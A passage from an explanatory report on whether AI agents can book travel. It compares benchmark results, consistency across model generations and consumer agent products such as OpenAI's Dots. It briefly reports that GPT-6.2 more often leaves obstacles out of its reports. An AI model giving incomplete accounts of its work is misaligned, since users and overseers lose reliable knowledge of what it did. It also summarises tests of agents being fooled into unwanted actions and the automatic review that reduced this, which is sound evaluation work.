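| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |

Both companies' newer models were much safer, and this improvement was larger than their improvement on OSWorld 2.0. If the pattern holds for travel, a current agent may still fail to book a complicated trip but be less likely to leave the user with a booking they didn't want.

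OpenAI's result needs some caution because the company wrote the test, and tasks chosen for fooling older models would favour a newer one. Adding an automatic review of the agent's actions reduced Sol's rate from 22.0 to 4.3 percent, which brought the older model close to Astra's rate without the review. With the review, Astra's rate fell to 1.8 percent.

### Completing a task once and completing it every time

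To find out whether newer models are more consistent, a tester has to run several generations of models repeatedly on the same tasks.

Anthropic tested related models on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in office, shopping and research applications. The agents used direct tools instead of operating web pages, so the results don't measure success rates for browser bookings, but they are a rare comparison of consistency across related models. The table converts Anthropic's percentages into numbers of tasks.

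| Model | Succeeded in all three runs | Succeeded in one or two | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 9 | 20 |

Fable 5.1 was the most predictable of the five models. Of the tasks it completed at least once, it completed 90 percent on every attempt, compared with 81 percent for Opus 4.8. After one successful trial, a user would therefore have more reason to expect another success from Fable 5.1 than from Opus 4.8.

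Fable 5.1 became more predictable because it failed more tasks in all three runs, leaving fewer with mixed results. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each completed 79 tasks in all three runs, only two more than Opus 4.8. Averages hide the rise in consistent failures, and so would a test that counted only whether a model could ever do the task.

Only Fable 5.1 ran with Anthropic's safeguards on, which complicates the comparison. The safeguards ended four of its 324 runs, and these counted as failures. If those runs had succeeded, the number of tasks Fable 5.1 completed on every attempt might have been up to four higher.

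Anthropic ran each OSWorld 2.0 computer-use task five times but reports only the average. The closest published comparison is by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who found Claude Sonnet 4.6 more consistent than GPT-5. Those models are about half a year apart but come from different companies, so the difference in consistency doesn't measure progress from one generation to the next.

The evidence is therefore uneven:

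| Kind of improvement | Evidence across generations | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average success | OSWorld, WebArena and Online-Mind2Web, from 2023 to 2026 | Test versions, harnesses and graders changed |
| More tasks completed at least once | Toolathlon, for recent Claude models | These tasks don't use a browser |
| More tasks completed every time | Toolathlon, for the same models | No comparable series for travel purchases |
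| Longer tasks completed | OSWorld 2.0, for models released in 2026 | The series is short, and few of its tasks resemble a booking |

### Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4

The newest models have impressive results on long professional tasks, but these are weak evidence of how well they can operate a travel site. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) emphasises coding, reasoning and vision. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Google's model as a cheaper option for complex coding and analysis.

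One of the largest improvements is on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude's score rose from 17.9 percent with Fable 5.1 to 41.3 percent with Fable 5.2 (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). Agents have become far better at working alone for long periods, which should also help them book trips that involve many sites.

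AutomationBench tasks are closer to bookings in one respect, because each must end with the right changes to a company's records. Agents work in a simulated company with 47 applications, where they must follow written policies and avoid planted distractions. They use the applications through APIs rather than web pages.

| Model | AutomationBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% |
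| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 56.3% |

The first four scores come from OpenAI's comparison, the next two from Vonk's account of Anthropic's table, and the last from AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), which cites Google. Small differences between companies' scores could be due to their test settings. But the Claude series' score almost tripled between June and November. An unknown part of that increase is due to safeguards that ended some of Fable 5's runs.

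These results are most encouraging for travel companies that offer a direct interface, although the best model failed more than four tasks in ten. An agent that follows a company's policies and updates the right records should also be better at applying a traveller's conditions.

There is less evidence for browsers. In *Claude Fable 5 Is the New SOTA Browser Agent*, Raman reported in July that Fable 5 scored 80 percent on the Browser Agent Benchmark, 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5. The post promotes a commercial browser service. Raman suggests that the model needs fewer actions because it targets them more accurately, which fits the progress on finding controls in screenshots. Fable 5.1 scored 72.0 on Browser Use's ranking, but differences in tasks, harnesses and scoring can easily account for 8 points, so the lower score doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

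The most relevant finding so far for GPT-6.2 is that it more often leaves obstacles out of its reports. This is a finding about honesty and doesn't show how many bookings the model can complete.

### From Operator to dots

Consumer products have changed even more than the benchmarks. Claude's computer use launched in October 2024 as a tool for developers. Operator was OpenAI's first such product for consumers, initially available only to US subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Users gave it a task and could watch it work in a browser on OpenAI's servers.

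ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025 and combined browsing with research and other tools, so users no longer had to choose a separate product for each part of a task. For example, a user planning a holiday could have it compare neighbourhoods, search for hotels and begin a booking.

Google made a similar change for developers in June 2026 by adding computer use to its general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash model. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that developers can use the model to build agents for browsers, phones and desktops. A travel company can therefore build a booking agent without training a special model to click and type.

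Dots, which OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026, also work between conversations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes them as persistent agents with their own virtual computers. A dot could watch fares to San Diego for a week instead of searching once. This is convenient, but it gives the agent more time to act on an old instruction after the travelers' plans have changed.

The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reports that during the launch, OpenAI's Holly Li asked a dot named Dottie for an update on the previous night's user testing. Dottie acknowledged the request, then said nothing for about ten seconds. When Li asked again, it replied that it was still checking, and Li joked that it was having a "slow morning".

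One ten-second delay is too little evidence to call dots unreliable, as some coverage did. It adds little to a booking that takes ten minutes, and a slow answer is better than an invented one. The demonstration shows that users need to be able to tell whether an agent is working or stuck. Dots help with this by letting users inspect their cloud computer and browser.

Users can also set rules that allow an action, block it or require approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, an early tester's dot found an unsent invoice, prepared it and sent it once the tester approved. The couple could use these rules to let a dot search freely but require approval before it pays for anything.

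The invoice is a good example of how the product should work, but OpenAI selected it. Independent users' accounts can help find problems that a company's tests missed, if they describe the request and what the seller recorded. OpenAI warns that dots can make mistakes and recommends reviewing consequential work. Most people would consider a $1,566 hotel booking consequential.
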